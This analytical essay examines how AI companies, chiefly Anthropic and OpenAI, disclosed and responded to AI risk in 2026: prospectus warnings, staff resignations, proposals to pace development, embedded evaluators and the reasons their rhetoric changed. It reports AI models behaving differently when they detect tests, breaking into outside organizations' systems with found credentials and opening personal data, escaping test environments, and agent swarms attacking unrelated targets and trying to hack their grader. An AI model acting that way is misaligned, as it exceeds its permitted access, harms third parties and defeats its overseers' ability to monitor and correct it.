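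Gadinis (2026), who teaches corporate law at Berkeley, picks out two further admissions by Anthropic: its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and it does not monitor everywhere they are used. He praises the company for writing rules and explaining its decisions but thinks its monitoring still leaves it exposed. He points out that insiders at Enron and Lehman Brothers knew about their companies' problems long before anyone else did.

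Together, these passages mean that Anthropic relies on its models to help check its models, while becoming less sure it can tell when they misbehave. Companies don't often tell investors that their quality control may weaken as their products improve.

Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI accident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. The insurance rules it had suggested to Governor Newsom in 2024 might therefore work for moderate accidents, but after the largest ones, victims or taxpayers would bear most of the loss.

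### Commercial pressure

Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends heavily on having the best models, and that the models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Any of its competitors could have said the same, but the pressure on Anthropic is clearer from its financial commitments. According to Mills, the company has promised to spend $750 billion on computing, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand. If Anthropic fails to meet certain obligations, it could default on others.

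Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, $750 billion equals about 11 years of sales. This comparison exaggerates the burden, because revenue had grown 45% in three months and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Even so, a company with bills this large can withstand a six-week delay much more easily than a two-year one. The document that contains Anthropic's warnings about going too fast also includes contracts that it can pay for only by continuing to grow.

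Anthropic also told investors that it might give up money for safety. In a letter at the front of the prospectus, its founders recalled holding back their most capable model until they had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects. Shareholders who read these disclosures before buying would find it hard to complain that they weren't warned about a later delay.

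These arrangements let Anthropic hold back a model but seldom require it to. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outside shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Hardly any investors could afford that large a stake in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

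Sharma, who works on AI standards, suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The finance chief would work out which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe customers and what would happen to executives' pay. A company that published the results would tell investors more about its ability to stop a launch than it could by adding more warnings.

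### Which warnings contain information

Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests of their hacking skills. In one case, a model found a password and used it to get administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

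A disclosure that another company could print unchanged is probably boilerplate. Three passages from the prospectus give different results on this test.

Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which might hurt its business. The warning is reasonable, but investors who know that Anthropic sells AI learn almost nothing from it, because OpenAI, Google or Meta could use the same wording, and Nvidia could use it with very few changes.

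The sentence on existential risk is only partly specific to Anthropic. Any frontier developer could use most of it, though Coca-Cola could not. A developer without worried employees would have to leave out the statement that concerns exist "within our organization". Investors learn from that statement that some employees are worried, but not how many or how likely they think a catastrophe is. Anthropic could hardly have denied the concern, since several of those employees had already spoken in public.

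Only Anthropic could have published the account of the four models, which covers what happened, how one of them got in and what the company concluded. A skeptic could look for the affected organizations and ask whether they agree. The passage would still score below the maximum on Jaworski and Sutton's scale if Anthropic did not also describe what it had changed to stop this from happening again.

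A company unconcerned about AI risk would have had nearly as strong a legal reason to disclose the same four incidents, so the most specific passage is not necessarily the best evidence of concern. The incidents do show that capable models sometimes break into systems they have no permission to enter, even when their developer is watching for trouble. That makes Anthropic's warnings about oversight more credible, whatever its reasons for publishing them.

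Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, accepts that the prospectus covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents, but objects that it presents each only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He compared the filing with his own register of 103 AI risks, which tracks who has been harmed, and found that Anthropic mentioned excessive reliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills. Investor filings are meant to describe risks to the company, so even a very thorough list of risk factors can omit harms for which nobody is likely to sue it.

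### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX had the same legal duties as Anthropic and also trains large AI models. Its chief executive had been calling AI a threat to civilization for years, so its lawyers had a similar reason to warn investors of the danger. If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first to go so far, SpaceX's lawyers chose not to. Gadinis also contrasts the tone of the two filings. SpaceX described the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its chatbot Grok as "intended to provide users with greater flexibility and control".

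The law alone does not explain why Anthropic wrote what it did. Anthropic may be more concerned about AI risk. Gadinis develops another possible reason, that the companies have different customers. xAI relies on advertising and wants people to keep talking to its chatbot, while Anthropic sells to banks, insurers and drugmakers that value predictability. SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to describe, so AI is a smaller part of what its investors are buying.

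OpenAI would be a better comparison because it sells much the same product as Anthropic to many of the same customers. It had filed confidentially by June, but at the end of October its share sale was "now expected next year" (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Investors still had no public prospectus to read. Once OpenAI publishes one, they can check how it describes the unreleased model that left its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems in 2026, and whether its account is as detailed as Anthropic's.

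## Resignations and the 2026 calls to slow down

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that people inside the company had raised concerns about existential risk. Some of those people had already spoken in public, and one had resigned. Employees who speak out can lose pay, shares and the goodwill of future employers, so they often risk more by giving a warning than a company does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected any substantial slowdown in January 2026 but was asking for some kind of slowdown by September.

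### Employees who refused to stay quiet

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox exposed the agreements in May, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's vested shares. He may have lost nothing in the end, but what he expected to lose when he refused is a better measure of his concern.

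In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who raised concerns about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. All the signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

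Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is strong evidence that he was worried, since someone who merely disliked his employer would probably have signed and kept the money. It doesn't show that OpenAI's executives were worried. Before May 2024, silence from OpenAI's former staff was very weak evidence that they weren't worried, because the agreements gave them a financial reason to keep quiet.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

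Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, warning in a post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. More than 100 million people saw the post within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a million.

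Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. Opposition to new data centers became a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Many people who already resented the industry were ready to hear that it was dangerous. A claim can also gain credibility through repetition, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

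It isn't clear how much Coxon gave up. Anthropic listed its shares about ten weeks after he left. Employees of technology companies usually keep the shares they have earned and forfeit the rest, so his loss could have been small or enormous.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

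The statement about the missing plan may be the most useful part of the episode, because it describes the company rather than anyone's feelings, and colleagues could have contradicted it if it were wrong. Hubinger's estimate of the risk was less surprising, since Amodei, Coxon's former chief executive, has himself put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Coxon and Amodei may therefore have disagreed less about the danger than about whether anyone should carry on despite it.

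Public resignations are a poor way to compare how dangerous companies' models are, because they also depend on how many worried people each company employs. In a hypothetical example where 1% of worried employees resign publicly each year, a company with 400 worried employees can expect four resignations a year, and a company with 50 can expect one every two years, even if their models are equally dangerous. Anthropic recruits people partly on its reputation for safety, so it probably employs more worried people than most of its rivals.

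Hubinger could apparently say all this while running one of the company's main safety teams, which counts in Anthropic's favor, especially compared with the agreements OpenAI was using in 2024. But firing him while Coxon's audience was paying attention, just before a share sale, would have hurt the company badly. Anthropic's tolerance would be more convincing if it had extended to a critic who had no public attention.

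In July, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, and employees took little risk in signing it alongside their own founders. In late November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

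### Amodei's change of position

In a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI was so simple that somebody would use it. If every company in the democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement. He still thought humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully.

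Elsewhere in the essay, he criticized people who treat abstract arguments as proof that AI will destroy humanity. His own forecast that rival governments would never cooperate was about as hard to test as those arguments.

By June, Anthropic was asking for at least the option of slowing down. On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to use that option in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He used "pacing" to mean improving models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up.

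The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping build its successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that, left unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. In the CBS News interview *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the pace a warning sign.

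His second reason was the incident in which OpenAI's models reached the systems of Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They tried to hack the program grading them, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same aims could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He pointed out that Anthropic and others had had similar but less severe incidents.

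Both developments came after the January essay, so Amodei had new evidence for changing his mind. He also gave a forecast that people can check by September 2027. But neither development resolves his earlier objection that authoritarian states would carry on developing AI. He now proposed to negotiate with them and keep restricting their access to advanced chips. By November he could point to one modest result, a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

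Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared studying them to prevent such behavior to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but the organizers of the 2023 pause letter had also wanted time for shared rules and outside audits, which companies could have started on without more capable models to study.

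### Three steps, one of them binding

The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
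3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its competitors did. The second step requires cooperation from other companies and, for some measures, help from governments, because agreements between rivals can be legally difficult. The third requires cooperation from other countries.

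The step that bound Anthropic immediately, being watched by evaluators, did not slow anything down, because a company can train its next model as fast as it likes while evaluators watch. Amodei called the step the key to verification, and it matters because no company can safely agree to hold back unless it can find out whether the others are doing so. But in September, whether Anthropic would move more slowly still depended on other people.

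### Reactions in September

Sam Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace itself, and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Anthropic was a major customer for Musk's data centers (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Neither endorsement committed OpenAI or SpaceX to slower training.

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and Amodei himself promoted the proposal as a way for developers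 to do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic would therefore give up less than a company trying to catch up. That doesn't make the proposal bad, since no leading company would sign an agreement that ruined it.

Politicians from both parties responded to Coxon. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The White House was less receptive. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, replied to the companies that they were free to slow down.

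Sacks had identified a real weakness in the companies' position, since no law required Anthropic or OpenAI to train models as fast as they did. Amodei answers that a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. How much a company does on its own is therefore a fair test of its sincerity, and the companies' conduct over the next three months provided some evidence.

### The White House Accord

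Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". No signatory promised to slow down, and the accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Trump compared it to a constitution, and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

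Amodei's signature on the accord is weak evidence of concern, because companies with very different views of the danger also signed it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had played down the danger in 2023, sat beside Trump and said that "safety is how trust is earned". The accord gave some political support to Amodei's first step, since the signers agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. That was probably as much as Trump would accept, given that he had promised the same day not to "stifle" AI.

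### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei called for a slowdown. In August it said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns, and later that month it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. It paused work again on September 20, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's account from November, says that this pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until October 1. When training resumed, the models had no live internet access.

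The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, but OpenAI did give something up by pausing. Its motives are less clear. Even a company that didn't care about humanity's fate would have good reasons to stop if its models kept getting out, because it could face lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. The pauses are better evidence that OpenAI had trouble containing its models than that its executives feared extinction.

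Earlier events inside OpenAI are another reason not to give it much credit. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that the company's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models first broke into other organizations' systems. The report appeared on September 29, during Altman's speech at a conference. OpenAI was launching a personal assistant and other more independent AI products there, even though it had stopped training its strongest models.

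Around the same time, Altman said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could be a sacrifice, since a listing raises money and lets employees sell their shares. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it had another way to raise money while it waited.

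### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic kept its promise on embedded evaluators within five weeks. On October 15, the company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive details.

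The case for such access is that a company controls the evidence in its own reports, however long they are. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

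Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, because publishing ways to speed up research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR itself says was open to several interpretations. METR had negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so Anthropic at least cannot redact a report unnoticed.

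The finding also suits Anthropic, because it supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down and shows customers and investors that Anthropic's models are very good at research. A finding that embarrassed the company would be a better test of the arrangement.

A month before the evaluators arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up the audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

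The last objection is the hardest to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money, and it has brought in two more organizations, SecureBio and Accenture. None of the evaluators can order Anthropic to stop. But if Anthropic removed METR now, it would have to explain the decision publicly, so the promise constrains it a little.

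### Fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei published a second essay on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. By then, he could not have been trying to raise the price at which Anthropic first sold its shares. He again rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

He asked for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. It went further than his June proposal because the government could block a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he also said that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most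 areas and that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued.

Under the speed limit, a developer that finished a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to improve future models, which would give people a chance to study it first. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He announced a 14-day wait for Anthropic itself, as an experiment.

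Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much these waits would delay AI progress. If, from January 2027, every improved model had to wait 60 to 90 days, AI would take about two months longer to automate AI research fully, and three and a half to five months longer to automate nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The delays accumulate because each generation of models starts work on the next one late. These figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that even the short wait would have some effect.

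The mathematician Häggström (2026) harshly criticized Amodei's second essay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off, in which case six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

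The six-week delay that Anthropic announced the same day affected pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so it applied to a model that did not yet exist. Amodei said the company had needed a higher standard of alignment and security before continuing, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

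Lifland calculates that this six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so training starts with better methods. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a late model may lose customers to a rival even if the underlying science hardly slows. A delay can therefore hurt a company commercially and still do little for safety beyond the repairs the company makes while it waits.

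Readers of the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether even the commercial cost was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it. The examples of Coxon and Hubinger make that more plausible at Anthropic than at most companies, and METR's team may be able to check.

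### Why a worried company might still not stop

Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait it recommends for everyone. The company might want credit for restraint while giving up as little as possible. It might also believe that the world would be less safe if it slowed down much more than its rivals.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended the second view with rough numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic is first to build extremely powerful AI, and 60% if anyone else is. Anthropic then improves the odds by staying in the race, however small its chance of winning.

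That holds only if Anthropic's presence does not make the others more reckless, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the extra competition lowers the others' odds from 60% to 55%, and Anthropic has a one-in-five chance of winning, the overall odds are 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 55%, or 60%, the same as if Anthropic had stopped. Amodei believes that Anthropic's example makes rivals more careful, which would raise the odds instead. Any developer that considers itself the most responsible can make the same calculation, so they could all keep racing for the same reason.

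Lifland's more basic disagreement with Amodei is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei wrote in September that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, his modest delays could be a useful start. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. On that view, Amodei's delays are far too small, slowing down within the United States cannot be enough, and the government should pause AI research soon and use the time to negotiate with China.

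### Costs paid and costs promised

The companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month, although Amodei's second essay lists paused launches among its voluntary steps. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

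| Measure | Cost already paid by early December 2026 | What still depends on others, or on a later choice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Less than four weeks of some training | Nothing; both pauses are over |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Staff time and some secrecy | Anthropic can end the access |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The first weeks of a six-week wait | Anthropic decides in January whether to extend it |
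| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Probably little so far | Anthropic judges which models "advance the frontier" |
| 60- to 90-day wait for everyone | None | Congress has to pass a law |
| Shared limits on the pace of progress | None | Rivals have to agree, with government help |
| Agreement with China | None for the companies | Both governments have to agree |

The losses in the second column are real but small relative to the companies' size, and the largest potential losses are all in the third column. A company that says it will slow down if everyone else has to gives up nothing until somebody accepts the offer. If nobody does, the company gets credit for the offer and keeps its competitive position.

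Such an offer is still more useful than saying nothing, because others can cite it. A legislator who wants a waiting period can now quote the head of a leading developer in favor of one, and Anthropic would find it awkward to lobby against its own proposal. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. A bill requiring a 60-day wait would show whether the companies that agreed with Amodei in September would accept it as law.

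## What drove the changes

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate to license the most capable AI models in 2023, opposed government approval in 2025, and agreed in September 2026 that the industry should slow down. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also knew the technology well in 2023, but he played down the danger. An explanation of how AI companies talk about risk has to cover both why the same company changed its tone and why companies familiar with the same technology disagreed.

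Stronger models, founders' beliefs, staff, regulation, customers, investors and public opinion could all have contributed. They would have produced different patterns across companies and years, so the record can at least rule out some of them as the whole explanation.

### Stronger models and real incidents

If executives were reacting only to what AI could do, their warnings would have grown stronger as models improved, and the companies with the best models would have warned most. Much of this happened. The large technology firms offered reassurance in the 2010s, when AI recognized images and played games. The laboratory heads signed the extinction statement within three months of GPT-4's release, and two of them called for a slowdown in 2026 after models had broken into other organizations' systems.

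Saeri and colleagues found that companies developing general-purpose AI also acknowledge more of its risks. Among the world's 100 largest companies, the 13 developers acknowledged an average of 8.1 of the 24 listed risks, compared with 2.9 for all 100. But companies did not acknowledge risks more often when experts considered them more severe. Across the 24 risks, the correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28), so any positive relationship is probably weak.

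Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai began to sound more relaxed in 2024 and 2025 even though the models kept improving, so capability doesn't explain that change either. At the Paris summit in 2025, Pichai sounded much less worried than Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, although they had the same models and shareholders. Their difference in tone must have had another cause, such as their beliefs or their roles.

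Specific incidents probably drove the changes more than a general rise in AI ability did. Within weeks of disclosing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI slowed some of its work and asked for stricter rules. Amodei also cited the incident when he called for pacing AI development. OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed earlier internal warnings, so they may have taken the danger seriously only after seeing real damage, or they may have reacted mainly because the incident had become public.

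### Founders and staff

Founders' beliefs best predict who warned about AI risk. Altman, Amodei and Shane Legg had warned early, and all three signed the extinction statement. Mark Zuckerberg, who had dismissed the danger, did not sign it.

But a fixed belief should produce a fairly steady message, and Amodei reversed his position on slowing down within eight months in 2026. Nothing suggests that he or Altman ever stopped thinking AI was dangerous. They changed their minds about what to do, or at least what to ask for. A company's documents also may not reflect its founder's beliefs, as the milder warnings in SpaceX's prospectus suggest.

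Some changes came soon after employee protests, as we would expect if employee pressure were the main cause. Google published its AI principles in 2018 after staff objected to its military work. The employees' open letter of July 2026 mentioned pacing the frontier two months before Amodei used nearly the same phrase as a title. But some of Anthropic's co-founders had signed the letter, so it's hard to tell whether the staff persuaded the leaders or the reverse. Jacob Coxon resigned only four days before Amodei's essay appeared, which was probably too little time for Anthropic to plan for outside evaluators in response.

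Altman also walked OpenAI's employees through three proposals for pacing that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. But several prominent safety researchers had left OpenAI in 2024, and Altman's public tone still softened over the following year. Worried staff were therefore not enough to keep a company warning about AI risk when its other interests conflicted with doing so.

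### The prospect of regulation

Politics explains the timing of many of the changes. Companies set up the Partnership on AI when they feared new rules. Altman proposed licensing when Congress was considering how to respond to ChatGPT, then dropped the idea under an administration that wanted little oversight.

The calls to slow down in 2026 also came after governments had begun to act. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry in August to a motor race under a caution flag. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and other AI leaders had endorsed Hassabis's proposal for a standards body to test such models. A company that expects rules soon has good reason to help shape them, whether or not it fears its own models.

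Companies responded to the threat of regulation in opposite ways. In 2016 they offered reassurance and self-policing, while in 2023 OpenAI warned about AI risk and asked for a regulator. The threat therefore explains the timing of companies' statements better than their content. It also can't explain why, under the same administration in 2025, Anthropic kept warning and campaigned for state laws while OpenAI softened its tone.

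### How companies write about safety

Another way to look for the influence of regulation is to study company documents. In *What is Safety?* (2026), De, Lima and Zou studied 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and drew on the top 25 results for each. The collection, completed by July 2025, contains 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research documents.

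The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language supports the power of the people who use it. Two of them separately labeled the themes in a sample of documents and revised their list of labels until it was clear and consistent. One then applied the list to all 75 documents. The team looked at what the companies discussed, how they phrased it and what they left out.

All three companies described a wide range of dangers. Anthropic mentioned terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons, and Google discussed models that get around safeguards when their aims conflict with human instructions. Anthropic compared its safety tests to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights of new aircraft. But the companies presented themselves as best qualified to manage these dangers. They divided responsibility among developers, users and governments,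 and said little about who would be accountable for harm that had already happened.

The companies also wanted light rules. Anthropic asked for regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. Google did accept that companies alone should not set the standards for a few uses that could transform society, because that would be undemocratic.

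Although the three companies had different founders and customers, they all described severe dangers, emphasized their own expertise and favored limited regulation in much the same way. This is roughly what one would expect if all three were writing with regulators in mind. It is weaker evidence about whether they were sincere. De and colleagues interpret the companies' statements that safety work is never finished as giving them leeway for failures, but a company that was honest about the limits of its tests would write the same thing.

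The study can't show how the language changed, because it groups OpenAI's 2018 Charter with documents from 2025. It doesn't include Meta, Nvidia or the trade associations for comparison, and it covers only public documents. The researchers describe their reading as interpretive and say it does not generalize. They recommend studies that follow company language over time alongside regulation, market pressure and public debate. Such studies could count, for example, how often each company mentioned loss of control in each quarter since 2018.

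### Customers and investors

A company competing for customers would tell its buyers what they want to hear, which fits the different tones of the Anthropic and SpaceX filings. Competition also helps explain why companies weakened their pledges, since both Anthropic and OpenAI cited less careful rivals. It explains changes in tone over time less well, because OpenAI faced strong competition in 2023, 2025 and 2026 but sounded different each time.

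A company preparing to sell shares might keep quiet about AI risk to avoid frightening investors, or warn about it to make its technology sound powerful. Amodei published his call for pacing while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, so fear of alarming investors did not silence him. But Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

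Investors might welcome a slower race. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepted that the companies may be sincere but thought they could also use a slowdown to catch up with the effects of their own rapid progress. Both motives are plausible in 2026, but they don't explain the extinction statement of 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic were not close to a public share sale.

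### Public opinion

Much of the American public already feared AI in 2023, but several companies still softened their tone over the next two years. Executives could ignore public hostility until it began to interfere with construction. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count Lichtenberg cites. That summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new data centers.

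Polls in 2026 were bad for the industry. Angelo's *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of US voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was moving too fast.

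In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is close to what Amodei had proposed in an essay six days earlier. The essay may have influenced the answers, and the companies may already have known from their own research what people wanted. But public opinion can't explain why only some executives warned about extinction in 2023, because they all faced the same public.

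### The causes compared

In the table below, "strong" means the timing, the differences between companies and some direct evidence all fit the cause. "Partial" means only some of these fit, or the evidence comes from one company. "None" means the record contains little or no support. These ratings are judgments, and a reasonable reader could rate several causes one step higher or lower.

| Case | Models and incidents | Founders' beliefs | Staff | Regulation | Customers and rivals | Investors | Public opinion |
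|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance, 2016–18 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | None | None | Partial |
| Withheld models, 2019–26 | Partial | Strong | None | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Partial | Strong | None | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| Joint pledges, 2023–26 | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | None | None |
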